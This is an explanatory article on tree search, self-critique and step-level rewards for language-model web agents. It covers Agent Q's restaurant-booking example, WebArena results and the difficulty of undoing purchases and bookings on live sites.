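# Tree search and self-critique in language-model web agents: using the model's own step rankings as reward

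## Web agents and the problem of rewarding a single step

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser for a user. Given a request in ordinary language, the model reads the current page, issues a command such as a click, reads the resulting page, and repeats this until it returns an answer or finishes the task. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to improve these agents by letting them try more than one action on a page, having a language model judge which action looks best, and training the agent on the results. In some of these systems, the same model proposes and judges the actions, and it is unclear how much a model can learn from its own judgments.

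### One booking, fourteen steps

In *Agent Q*, Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) gave their agent requests such as booking a table for four at Cecconi's on May 22, 2024 at 7 p.m. through OpenTable, a restaurant reservation site. In a plausible run, the agent searches for the restaurant's name (steps 1 and 2), opens the right page (3), opens the calendar and picks May 22 (4 and 5), sets the party size to four (6), sets the time (7) and presses the button to find a table (8). It then takes the 7 p.m. slot (9), chooses indoor or outdoor seating (10), types a name, a phone number and an email address (11 to 13) and completes the reservation (14). The actual bookings took 13.9 steps on average.

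At every step, the model needs a representation of the page. This can be the document object model (DOM), the tree of elements from which the browser builds the page, or the accessibility tree, a simpler description that browsers produce for screen readers. Models that can process images may instead get a screenshot with a numbered box around each clickable element, so that they can name their target. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o numbered screenshots for tasks that involve images and only the accessibility tree for tasks that do not. The model acts through a small set of commands: click, type, scroll, open an address, go back and stop. The Agent Q agent could also ask the user for help, which is useful when the requested booking time is unavailable.

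Agent Q's model writes a plan on the first step, a short thought before each command and an explanation after it. These notes also serve as its memory. A DOM can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), so Putta and colleagues kept only the current page and the agent's past actions, including its notes. The history at step t is h_t = (a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), where each a is an action and o_t is the current page. The policy π(a|h) is the probability that the model proposes action a given history h.

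Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A decision process has states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only evidence about the state. In the booking, the state includes OpenTable's free tables at that moment and any changes other diners are making to them, but the agent observes only one page. It has to look to find out whether 7 p.m. is free. An action that brings the booking no closer may therefore still be good because of what it reveals, and any method of grading single steps has to allow for that.

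### What a 0 or a 1 tells the agent

An attempt on OpenTable succeeded only if the agent entered the right date and time, the right party size, and correct user details, and clicked the final button. Putta and colleagues had GPT-4-V, an OpenAI model that reads images, check the last screenshot and the list of actions and return 1 for success and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, a single signal at the end of an attempt.

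Now let the agent slip at step 6 and leave the party size at two. It does the other thirteen steps perfectly and gets 0. An agent that never left the home page gets 0 as well. Working out which steps of a long attempt caused its success or failure is called credit assignment, and the outcome reward gives very little help with it. Agent Q's formal set-up makes this plain. It does not discount later rewards, and the reward r is zero at every step but the last, so the total reward from step t onwards is

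G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_14 = R, for every t,

where R is the final 0 or 1. Step 1, step 6 and step 14 all get the same credit.

Suppose a booking takes 14 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, and any wrong step ruins the booking. The agent then succeeds in 0.95^14, or about 49%, of attempts. Learning that an attempt failed raises the chance that step 6 was wrong from 5% to only 0.05/0.51, or about 10%. The average failed attempt contains about 1.4 wrong steps and 12.6 right ones, so a training method that makes every action in a failed attempt less likely mostly penalizes correct steps. In a seven-step task, the chance that a given step was wrong after a failure would be about 17%, so shorter tasks suffer less from the problem.

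Real mistakes are seldom so clear-cut. Suppose one option at step 6 leads to success 50% of the time and the other 40%. After ten attempts through each, the standard error on the difference between the two observed success rates is 22 percentage points, more than double the gap. An 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level requires about 385 attempts through each option, for just one step of one task. Training on outcomes alone works because the noise averages out over enough attempts, but attempts on a live booking site are slow and have consequences.

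A step reward is a signal for each intermediate action. Ideally, it would equal the action's Q-value, Q(h, a), which is the chance of success after taking action a at history h. In the toy booking, setting the party size to four at step 6 has a Q-value of 0.95^8, or about 0.66, because eight steps remain. Leaving it at two has a Q-value of 0. Given both values, the agent could learn to set the party size to four from a single visit to the page. But the website does not provide these values, so they have to be estimated, and a bad estimate can mislead the agent at every step.

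People can assign credit by hand, but slowly. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed failed runs of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and marked the first consequential error in each, meaning the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially lowered the chance of finishing in the remaining steps. They also split each task into m checkable subgoals and defined progress after step t, P(t), as the number of verified subgoals divided by m. The change P(t) − P(t−1) is in effect a step reward based on evidence from the site. The largest gains often came in the first few actions, and runs with substantial early progress still ended with a score of 0. Scrolling loops, unfinished exploration and premature answers were among the most common faults.

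The audit also found errors in the outcome reward. In each of four settings, the automatic scorer rejected between 9 and 14 of the 165 runs even though the agent had completed the task, for instance because a correct answer was in the wrong format. Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so any run that the scorer wrongly accepted still counted as a success. A method that learns only from final verdicts applies these errors to every step of the run.

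### The test environments, then and now

Most of the research uses a few environments. WebShop is a simulated online store where the agent must find a particular product. Putta and colleagues split its 12,087 tasks into 11,000 for training and 1,087 for testing. The tasks take 6.8 steps on average, half as many as OpenTable bookings, and the average person succeeds on 50% of them. WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of five kinds of site: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a code-hosting service and a map. A program checks the agent's answer or the final state of the site. WebArena-Lite uses 165 of those tasks, so repeated testing takes less computation. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on three sites that require the agent to understand images. Unlike in these environments, researchers don't control the live OpenTable site, and other customers keep changing it.

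People succeed on 78% of WebArena tasks and 89% of VisualWebArena tasks. Koh and colleagues wrote that agents in 2024 typically managed less than 20%, though their own comparison table listed specialised systems at 33.5% and above on WebArena. The gap has since closed. In January 2026, *OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reached 71.6% on WebArena using hand-written tips for each site. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) appears to have the highest score on the original benchmark, at 75.7% on all 812 tasks. On the 179 tasks that human testers had attempted, it scored 80.4% and the humans scored 78.2%. Three annotators checked every automatic verdict by hand for that result, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Steel.dev, a public leaderboard, omits it and ranks WebTactix first at 74.3%, but that figure leaves 13 tasks out of the denominator. Over all 812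 tasks, WebTactix would score 73.2%.

Two newer tests should not be confused with the original WebArena. WebArena-Verified is an audited edition with repaired scoring and instructions, and both OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* and the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) give scores on it. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) is a broader successor with 300 tasks on 20 sites, and 79 of the tasks require the agent to use audio or video.

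| System | Date | Test | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 2024 | WebArena | 13.1% | Koh and colleagues |
| GPT-4o with tree search | 2024 | WebArena | 19.2% | Koh and colleagues |
| OpAgent | January 2026 | WebArena | 71.6% | Guo and colleagues |
| cotomi Act | May 2026 | WebArena, verdicts checked by hand | 75.7% | Oyamada and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | WebArena-Verified | 67.3% | OpenAI |
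| NorthCUA-Pro | November 2026 | WebArena-Verified | 73.9% | *NorthCUA Technical Report* |
| GPT 6.1 Sol in Codex; Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | November 2026 | WebArena-Pro | 62.3% each | Kerboua and colleagues |

The models account for less of this rise than the table suggests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, attributes WebArena scores above 70% to a strong model combined with software that selects what the model reads, recovers from errors and checks that an action worked. In Gan and colleagues' audit, GPT 5.5 passed the automatic scorer on only 26% to 31% of WebArena-Lite tasks, under a limit of 15 or 25 steps, and human review raised that to between 35% and 38%. A 32-billion-parameter model that Guo and colleagues trained for the web reached 38.1% on WebArena when it worked alone, even with five tries per task. Their 71.6% score came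 from a four-part system that ran mostly on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The 2024 results on search and self-critique come from weak agents with a lot of room to improve, and a gain for an agent that scores 15% may not carry over to one that scores 75%. Oyamada and colleagues provide a little evidence from a high-scoring agent, which they had choose among several proposed actions and split long tasks into parts. Together, these techniques raised its score from 74.4% to 75.7% on all tasks, and from 76.5% to 80.4% on the 179 that humans had tried.

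### Where the idea came from

Game-playing programs used tree search before language models did. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran a massively parallel tree search. AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go with neural networks and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeatedly picks a branch, plays it out and updates the average result of every move on the path. Unlike a web agent, both programs had rules that determine who won and a board that a computer can easily copy and reset. In 2023, Yao and colleagues applied tree search to language models in *Tree of Thoughts*, where the branches are partial lines of reasoning and the model itself rates them.

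The step reward comes from separate work in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 used process reward models (PRMs), which learn from human labels on individual steps to judge a written solution line by line. Putta and colleagues credit this work with better results than training on final answers alone, but note that the labels take a lot of human effort. On the web, the labels would also become outdated, because the right click depends on what the page looked like that day.

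AI feedback replaces the human labeller with a language model. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained an assistant partly on a language model's judgments. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding language models, in which one model writes answers, grades them and trains on its own grades. The source of judgment has moved from the rules of Go to a human labeller, then to a language model, and finally to the model being trained. Each change makes judgments easier to collect but less independent of that model.

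Koh and colleagues had already run a tree search on realistic websites, but they did not train the model on what the search found. Agent Q added the training. On the booking page at step 6, its loop works like this:

1. The policy proposes several actions, say, setting the party size to four, opening the time menu, or pressing the search button straight away.
2. A judge ranks them by how useful each looks for the user's task. In Agent Q the judge starts from the same base model as the policy, which makes it a self-judge.
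3. The agent searches. It takes one of the actions, plays the attempt on to its end with the current policy (a rollout), receives a 0 or a 1, and updates the estimated value of every action on the path before it tries another branch.
4. Where two actions on the same page end up with clearly different values, the pair becomes a training example. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then adjusts the policy so that the better action becomes more likely and the worse one less likely, and the adjusted policy proposes the actions in the next round.

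## How an agent searches a tree of web pages

An agent that uses search treats the task as a tree. The start page is the root, each action leads to another page, and the agent explores several branches before committing to one. Without search, the agent takes one action on each page and continues from the page it reaches. If it opens the wrong restaurant's page at step 3, the other eleven steps are wasted.

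### Pages as nodes, sampled actions as branches

A node is a page together with the history that led to it, because the right action on a page can depend on what the agent has already learned. For example, the agent should check whether 7 p.m. is available unless it already knows that time is full, in which case it should try another time or ask the user. In Agent Q, a node is therefore the history h from the booking example. Koh and colleagues store the actions that lead from the start to each page, and they give their judge screenshots from the whole path.

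A branch is an action that the agent could take from a node. A chess program can list every legal move, but a web agent can't list every possible action, because a page may contain hundreds of links and buttons, and a single text box accepts any string. Putta and colleagues therefore sample a fixed number K of actions from the policy π(a|h) and search only among those. Koh and colleagues prompt GPT-4o 20 times on each page, with enough randomness that the answers differ, and branch on the five most frequent actions.

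Search can only try actions that the policy proposes, so a bigger tree won't help if the policy never proposes the right one. An action that the policy proposes 5% of the time has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 samples, but only a 23% chance in five.

Duplicate proposals also waste samples. *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026), a tree search for agents that operate a whole desktop, discards a click at (300, 452) if the node already has one at (300, 450). *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) merges equivalent actions and gives the model a different amount of history for each proposal, so that the proposals vary more. It also discards impossible actions, such as clicking a disabled button, before trying them. In *Agent Alpha*, success rose steeply as the number of proposals per node increased from one to five, then levelled off, which suggests that the right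 action is usually either among the model's first few proposals or never proposed.

### Best-first search

Koh and colleagues published the first tree search that improved agents on realistic websites. Their algorithm keeps a priority queue, a waiting list from which the highest-scoring entry always comes out first. Four settings control it: the maximum depth d of a path, the number of branches b at each page, the budget c of pages to judge, and a stopping threshold θ. One search runs as follows:

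1. Take the page with the highest priority out of the queue.
2. Have the judge (here GPT-4o) estimate from the screenshots how close the page is to success, as a score v between 0 and 1.
3. If v is the highest score so far, record this page as the best one.
4. If v reaches θ, or the agent has now judged c pages, stop, return to the best page and continue the task from there.
5. Otherwise, if the path is still shorter than d, sample b actions, carry out each one, and add the resulting pages to the queue with priority v. Then start again at step 1.

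New pages enter the queue with their parent's score, because judging each one immediately would mean moving back and forth between pages more often, which is slow. Suppose the first page scores 0.5 and leads to pages A, B and C, which all enter the queue at 0.5. The agent scores A at 0.3, so A's children enter at 0.3. It then scores B at 0.7, so B's children enter ahead of C. If the pages below B keep scoring above 0.5, the agent may use its whole budget there without judging C. That is efficient if the judge is right about B, but the algorithm has no independent check if the judge overrates it.

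Koh and colleagues set d = 5, b = 5 and c = 20, and allowed five actions per task. A full tree with five branches at each of five levels has 3,905 pages below the root, so the agent judges about half a percent of them.

These settings raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. The 15.0% agent had the same five-action limit, while the 13.1% in the earlier table is for an agent that could take 30 actions. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, went from 7.6% to 16.7% on VisualWebArena and from 7.6% to 10.1% on WebArena. GPT-4o was the judge in these runs, so some of Llama's gain probably came from a stronger model's judgement rather than from search.

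The success rate rose most in relative terms on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, from 12.7% to 22.2%. On longer tasks it rose from 10.2% to 14.9%, about what one would expect if the agent is limited to five actions.

On a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, Koh and colleagues varied the size of the search. The agent succeeded on 24.5% of tasks without search, 32.0% with a budget of five pages, and 37.0% with a budget of 20. With five branches and a budget of 20, looking one step ahead gave 32.0%, two steps 35.0%, three steps 35.5% and five steps 37.0%. The last three results are within four tasks of each other, too close to rank. Breadth had a larger effect in one-step search, where cutting the branches from five to three lowered success from 32.0% to 26.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing several next pages before choosing one, rather than from planning further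 ahead.

A simpler way to use the same computation is to run the whole task several times and have the judge pick the best attempt. When Koh and colleagues tried this with the same judge, success levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts, below the 32.0% that tree search reached with a budget of five. That gap is four tasks out of 200 and could be chance. The full search reached 37.0%, a larger gap of fourteen tasks. With whole attempts, an agent that goes wrong at step 3 also can't keep steps 1 and 2 and try again from there. It has to finish every attempt before the judge sees it, so five attempts at a booking task on a live site could make five reservations.

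With c set to 20, a search agent may make up to 20 times as many model calls as an agent without search.

### Monte Carlo tree search in Agent Q

Best-first search judges a page by how promising it looks, while Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), as Putta and colleagues use it, continues the task from that page to the end to see whether it succeeds. Each round of MCTS has four phases.

*Selection.* The agent starts at the root and follows the action with the highest UCB1 score (upper confidence bound) at every node, until it reaches a node that it has not yet expanded. The score is

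UCB1(a) = Q(h, a) + c_exp · √( log N(h) / (1 + N(h′)) ).

Q(h, a) is the average result so far of taking action a at node h. N(h) is the number of visits to h, and N(h′) is the number of visits to the page that a leads to. The first term is higher for actions that have worked. The second is a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, scaled by the exploration constant c_exp.

*Expansion.* At the new node, the policy proposes K actions, each with a Q-value of zero. UCB1 scores them equally because none has results yet, so the agent uses the self-judge's ranking to choose which to try first.

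*Rollout.* The agent carries out the chosen action, lets the current policy finish the task and receives the outcome reward R.

*Backpropagation.* The agent then goes back up the path and updates every action on it:

Q(h, a) ← ( Q(h, a) · N(h, a) + R ) / ( N(h, a) + 1 ), then N(h, a) ← N(h, a) + 1.

This is just a running average. Take the booking page at step 6, and suppose that the agent has made seven rollouts there. With c_exp set to 1 and natural logarithms, the scores are:

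| Action | Successes | Q | Bonus | Score | Score after one more failure through the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set party size to four | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| Open the time menu | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Press the search button | 0 of 2 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The first action has the highest score, so the agent tries it again. If this rollout fails, the action's average drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and its bonus shrinks because it now has three visits. It is then tied with the second action, which also has one success in three visits. The untried third action's score rises from 0.81 to 0.83 because the total number of visits has grown. If every further rollout failed too, the third action would take the lead after five failures in all. With c_exp at 0, the agent would never try the third action, because the other two have each succeeded once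 and their averages can't fall to zero.

The example also shows that a few rollouts reveal little about how good an action is. Opening the time menu before setting the party size does no harm, so the first two actions are probably about equally good, and the difference between their averages (0.50 and 0.33) is due to chance. Yet a rollout from step 6 takes around nine more actions, and its result, a single 0 or 1, also changes the averages of the five actions before it.

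A Q-value also depends on the policy that takes the remaining steps. MCTS estimates an action's value under the current policy, and the same action would have a higher value under a policy that makes fewer mistakes in later steps.

On WebShop, MCTS raised the success rate of xLAM, an open model already fine-tuned for agent tasks, from 28.6% to 48.4%, close to the average person's 50.0%. Putta and colleagues had noticed that their model trained on outcomes nearly always chose from the first page of search results and rarely turned to the next one. Tree search can fix this because trying other branches takes the agent past the first page. WebShop's short tasks suit this method.

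### Averages, maxima and memory

Putta and colleagues didn't compare MCTS with best-first search, but *EXACT* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) did, using GPT-4o for both. Its version of MCTS skips the rollout and uses a model's estimate of the new page's value instead. MCTS beat best-first search on VisualWebArena's classified ads (37.6% against 33.8%) and forum (23.8% against 21.9%), and on WebArena's code-hosting site (19.9% against 13.8%). It did slightly worse on the VisualWebArena shop (29.4% against 30.3%). MCTS used 1.7 to 1.9 times as many tokens as best-first search, so the comparison doesn't establish that it would do better with the same amount of computation.

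Yu and colleagues then let the agent learn from earlier searches. After a task, the agent finds the actions where the model's estimate of the resulting page's value differed most from the value the search arrived at. For each action, the model writes down what it expected to happen, compares this with what did happen, and stores the lesson in a database. When the agent meets a similar page in a later task, it retrieves the lesson and adds it to the prompt. The full system, which also evaluates each page's prospects through a debate between model calls, scored 33.7% over all of VisualWebArena. It scored 30.2% without lessons for the policy, and only 21.9% without search.

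Tang and colleagues changed the backpropagation step. Their Agent Alpha keeps the best value found below an action instead of the average:

Q ← max(Q, V_new),

where V_new is a model's score between −1 and 1. They reason that the agent needs only one route that works, and an average buries a good route under the bad ones next to it. The effect was large. On OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks that includes some in a browser, Agent Alpha with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 64.3% with the maximum and 45.4% with the average.

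Using the maximum has drawbacks that may not show up in a desktop test. In the booking example, the first two actions would both have a value of 1 after a single success, so the agent could no longer tell a reliable action from a lucky one. Tang and colleagues assume that the same action always has the same effect, which is reasonable on a virtual machine but less so on a site where other diners are taking tables. Using the maximum also favours overrated pages. If an action's true value is 0.3 and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest of ten scores will average about 0.61.

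### How much of the gain comes from the tree

The reported scores of later systems are far higher than those Koh and colleagues got with GPT-4o. For two of these systems, the published details are enough to check whether better search explains the difference.

*Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui et al., 2025) splits the task into subtasks and searches a separate tree for each. To find the best-selling brand of early 2022, for example, the agent looks for the sales report, filters it by date, then adds up the sales. If the site has no such report, the agent rewrites the subtask to fit what it has found. It also keeps notes on what it tried at each web address and shares them between branches. While the main branch proceeds, the model assesses unexplored pages in the background and opens plain links ahead of time. It can't type or choose from menus ahead of time, because those actions need the live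 page.

Branch-and-Browse scored 35.8% on WebArena and 32.7% on VisualWebArena, against 19.2% and 26.4% for the search by Koh and colleagues. It took 12.4 minutes per successful task, compared with 20.8 for their method. With its tree switched off, Branch-and-Browse took 8.2 minutes and scored 23.9% on WebArena, still higher than the older agent with its full search. The tree added 11.9 points, 7.6 of which came from looking one step ahead with five branches.

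WebOperator returns to best-first search but reorders the waiting actions at every step. It takes safe, reversible actions first and puts off those that might permanently change the site or end the task. With GPT-4o, it reached 54.6% on WebArena. Dihan and colleagues compare this with 35.8% for Branch-and-Browse and 37.2% for WebPilot, an MCTS agent, and describe the conditions as identical. But the teams used different releases of GPT-4o, and the budgets aren't in the same units. WebOperator had 20 steps for the entire task, while Branch-and-Browse and WebPilot had 10 for each subtask, and Koh and colleagues had 20 for each search. If anything, WebOperator's budget looks the tightest.

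WebOperator's score rose from 24.4% with five steps to 42.7% with ten, 48.4% with fifteen and 54.6% with twenty. That curve is steeper than the one from Koh and colleagues, but the two measure different things. Many WebArena tasks take more than five steps even without a mistake, so some of WebOperator's extra steps just let the agent finish.

Dihan and colleagues also tested WebOperator on 155 WebArena tasks, adding its components in stages. The plain agent, with one action per page and no tree, solved 47.7%. Rejecting impossible actions, sampling several proposals and making them more varied raised this to 54.8%, a gain of eleven tasks. Adding a basic tree search then lowered it to 51.6%, a loss of five. Adding rules for ordering actions and a safer way of returning to earlier pages raised it to 60.0%, a gain of thirteen. A difference of five tasks out of 155 could be noise, but the result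 does show that adding a tree search doesn't always help. On the full benchmark, the finished system went back to an earlier page at least once in about 40% of the tasks it solved.

### Letting the model steer

All of these systems apply a rule written in advance, such as "take the highest score" or "maximize UCB1". Alternatively, the model can decide when to go back.

Yu and colleagues trained GPT-4o to explore and backtrack without an outer search algorithm. They took records of their tree searches on the classified-ads site and flattened each into one long sequence, including the dead ends, value estimates and steps back. After fine-tuning on 35 of these sequences, GPT-4o could try a search box, go back when the top result for a coffee maker was a sofa, and use the category filters instead. It scored 27.8% on this site, compared with 22.2% before training and 32.1% for the full tree search,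 and used well under half as many tokens as the search.

The 27.8% includes the tasks that the first copy of GPT-4o had trained on, where it scored 80%. It scored 18.6% on new tasks. A second copy, trained only on the actions that the search finally chose, scored 12.4% on new tasks. Judging from the overall scores, the first copy faced about 199 new tasks and the second 169, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The tasks left over after training are also probably harder than average. But when Yu and colleagues tested both copies on the same 169 tasks, the first, whose training included dead ends, also made better use of extra steps.

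*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) lets the agent direct the whole search. Each node covers a stretch of work, usually many actions, and the model writes a short summary card for it. One language model plays two roles. In the first, it reads the cards for every node, picks one node to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. In the second, it sees only the path to that node and carries out the instruction until it saves a new node or proposes an answer. In its first role, the model then accepts the answer or sends the work back to some node. No node has a score, and the software around the model only saves and restores states. Li and colleagues train both roles with reinforcement learning, treating each complete search as one attempt with one outcome reward. They also penalize individual turns. The penalty for a malformed command is as large as the reward for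 a success, and the penalty for work outside the instruction is a fifth of that.

Li and colleagues tested TreeFlex on BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent answers hard questions from a fixed collection of documents. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with TreeFlex scored 48.8%, against 41.5% for the same model trained to work in a single line. The relative gain was largest on the hardest questions (13.4% against 3.9%) and small on the easy ones (92.7% against 90.5%). TreeFlex used nearly six times as many document searches and reads as the single-line agent. To check whether that explained the result, Li and colleagues let the single-line agent answer five times and take a majority vote, which used almost as many searches and reads as TreeFlex. This raised its score to 44.0%, so about 4.8 points of the gain remained.

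A 9-billion-parameter model with TreeFlex solved 54.9% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The same base model with FoldAgent, which can branch off for a subtask but can't resume abandoned work, solved 43.3%. Training improved TreeFlex from 51.1% to 54.9%, while the share of attempts in which it returned to an earlier node fell from 43% to 12%. It may have learned to choose well the first time, in which case much of its earlier backtracking was repairing avoidable mistakes. The models are small, each had one training run, and neither test involves clicking through live pages. Li and colleagues also didn't run best-first search or MCTS over the same nodes, so the experiments don't separate the benefit of having a tree from the benefit of letting the model direct the search.

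### Fixed search and the stronger models of 2026

*TreeSeeker* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. At each round, the model chooses whether to continue a branch, open a new one, or abandon one and go back. It rates each option's value, uncertainty and risk as low, medium or high, and takes the option with the highest value plus uncertainty minus risk. This is a verbal version of UCB1 with a penalty for risk. The paper compares TreeSeeker with Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), a 2023 method that follows a fixed MCTS-style procedure, on three tests of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web. TreeSeeker scored 56.3%, 47.0% and 43.0%, while LATS scored 31.0%, 16.0% and 25.7%.

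LATS, an older method with a fixed search, also scored lower than IterResearch, an agent that uses no tree. IterResearch follows a single line and keeps rewriting its notes, and it scored 44.0%, 35.3% and 34.0% with the same model, GPT-5.2. Shi and colleagues ran LATS as a baseline on a kind of task it wasn't designed for, and a version tuned for web research might do better. Branching still helped TreeSeeker, whose score on the first test fell from 56.3% to 48.0% when the researchers stopped it from opening new branches or abandoning old ones.

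| System | Model | Test | Without branching | With branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | GPT-4o | WebArena | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| Putta and colleagues | xLAM | WebShop | 28.6% | 48.4% |
| Yu and colleagues, with reflection and debate | GPT-4o | VisualWebArena | 21.9% | 33.7% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o | WebArena | 23.9% | 35.8% |
| Dihan and colleagues, basic search | GPT-4o | 155 WebArena tasks | 54.8% | 51.6% |
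| Dihan and colleagues, full system | GPT-4o | 155 WebArena tasks | 54.8% | 60.0% |
| Shi and colleagues, steered by the model | GPT-5.2 | XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0% | 56.3% |
| Li and colleagues, steered by the model | Qwen3, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus | 41.5% | 48.8% |

Agent Alpha provides the best evidence for a fixed rule on recent models. With GPT-5-mini, it scored 64.3%, against 54.3% for an agent that makes three full attempts and keeps the best, though it took 3.6 times as long on the tasks it solved. With averages instead of maxima, the same tree search would have lost to the three attempts by nine points. With GPT-5.2, Agent Alpha scored 77.3% on OSWorld, above the human score of about 72%. The runner-up scored 72.6% using ten attempts with other models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of search from the choice of model. On the browser tasks alone, Agent Alpha came second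 with 67.4%, behind an agent without this search at 69.5%.

A fixed outer search can still help a model of GPT-5.2's generation, but it has to suit the task, and a textbook version may do harm. The evidence is stronger for letting an agent return to an earlier state than for any particular rule about when it should. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025 and is the strongest model in any of these experiments. The models of late 2026 plan further ahead and recover from more of their own mistakes, which leaves less for an outer search to fix. Consistent with this, Oyamada and colleagues gained about one point by choosing among several proposals and splitting up tasks, on an agent that already scored 74%.

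A fixed search still has one clear advantage for collecting training data. Agent Q learns from pairs of actions on the same page, each with a measured value, and UCB1 produces these pairs because its bonus makes the agent go back and try the alternatives. A model that steers its own tree may never try a second action on a page. After training, TreeFlex returned to an earlier node in only 12% of its software attempts, so the other 88% contain no such pair.

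## Going back on a real website, and actions that cannot be undone

Tree search needs a way to return to earlier pages. The next page in a best-first queue may be several clicks away on another branch, and MCTS can compare two actions on a page only if the agent visits that page twice. Researchers can restore any earlier state on a self-hosted test site, but not on OpenTable, where some clicks can't be undone.

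### Why the back button is not enough

The back button returns the browser to the previous page but, as Koh and colleagues point out, it can lose scroll position and any text the agent has typed. Pressing it also changes nothing on the server. Dihan and colleagues separate temporary state, such as scroll position and open tabs, from persistent state, such as the site's database and the browser's cookies. If an agent puts a lamp in a shopping basket and presses the back button, the earlier page reappears but the lamp stays in the basket. The next branch then starts from a different state than the one recorded in the search tree.

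To return to a page, Koh and colleagues' agent resets the whole test site and repeats the stored actions that led there. In the booking example, the party-size page at step 6 is five actions deep, so trying one more branch there takes a reset, five repeated actions and one new one. If the agent tries five proposals on that page, the first takes one action and the other four take six each, for a total of 25 actions and four resets to see five new pages. With MCTS, a rollout through step 6 takes all 14 actions, as many as a fresh booking, and saves only the model calls for the first five.

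*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) timed this kind of search on VisualWebArena. It took 12 to 16 minutes per task, depending on the site, while the same model without search took 68 to 88 seconds. Some of the extra time was spent judging pages and proposing actions, but the search also took two to three times as many browser actions.

Replay works only if the same actions lead to the same pages again, which is less certain on a live site. A live site also has no reset, so Gu and colleagues could not run the tree search on their two live benchmarks. Going back often fails even when resetting the site is not an issue. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) reports that its agent for graphical interfaces tried to backtrack in 35.8% of its tasks and recovered a valid state in 65.5% of those attempts.

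### Orders, payments and messages

A destructive action changes a site in a way that the agent can't reliably reverse. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an action is irreversible if no limited series of further actions can restore the old state without outside help, special privileges or unguaranteed compensation, such as a refund at the seller's discretion. The paper treats submitting a form as irreversible by default.

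Suppose the task is to buy one theatre ticket for $80, with no refunds. An agent that makes five complete attempts and keeps the best may spend $400 to get the one ticket it needs. MCTS has the same problem, because each successful rollout is a real purchase. If the policy succeeds half the time, the agent will buy about ten tickets in 20 rollouts, and it will buy more with a better policy.

Purchases and bookings made during the search also distort it. If the first rollout takes the last table at 7 p.m., a later rollout that tries an equally good action fails, and MCTS records a lower value for that action. Stopping just before the final click would avoid this, but Agent Q's outcome reward requires that click.

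Putta and colleagues acknowledge that actions on live sites cannot always be undone, and that unsupervised search there can produce risky behaviour with bank transfers or sensitive information. They also say that MCTS may need many risky interactions, that a different search method might suit live sites better, and that mistakes in emails, payments and filings limit where Agent Q can safely run. They suggest additional safety critics and human involvement in training. Agent Q's training reduces the risk after deployment, since the trained agent can work without search, but collecting the training data still requires search.

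Koh and colleagues say that a deployed agent should search only among non-destructive actions. On a live shopping site, their algorithm could place an order just to load the next page. They suggest a classifier that blocks destructive actions, hand-written rules for known sites, or a model that predicts what an action would do. Researchers have since tried versions of all three.

### Postponing risky clicks

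Dihan and colleagues' WebOperator scores actions before carrying them out and uses simple rules to spot risky ones. It treats scrolling and links as safe, but flags pressing Enter in a form and clicking most buttons, except those with labels such as "back" or "search". It holds flagged actions in a queue for later and keeps only the best of them when space runs short.

After each action, WebOperator checks the requests the browser sent. A GET request normally just fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server. If the action changed something, the agent discards the tree and starts a new one from the current page, because the earlier pages may no longer match the site.

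The second check confirmed only about 37% of the flagged actions as destructive. False alarms delay useful clicks, but missed destructive actions are worse, because the second check comes too late to stop them. The published rules treat every action by a logged-out user as safe, so they would not flag a restaurant booking made as a guest.

WebOperator can also go back in a way that takes less work than a full reset. It marks a page as a checkpoint if the page has its own address and looks the same after a refresh. To return to an earlier page, the agent opens the nearest checkpoint in a second browser tab and repeats only the remaining steps, such as scrolling or filling in a form. Before each step, it checks that the element it needs and the surrounding part of the page still match its records. If they don't, it closes the second tab and continues from where it was.

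On the 155-task test, most of the improvement over basic tree search came from better rules for choosing the next action. Checkpoints and the handling of destructive actions did not change the success rate, and the second-tab check led to two more completed tasks. However, the success rate is a poor measure of safety because it reflects an avoided mistake only if that mistake would have caused the agent to fail the task.

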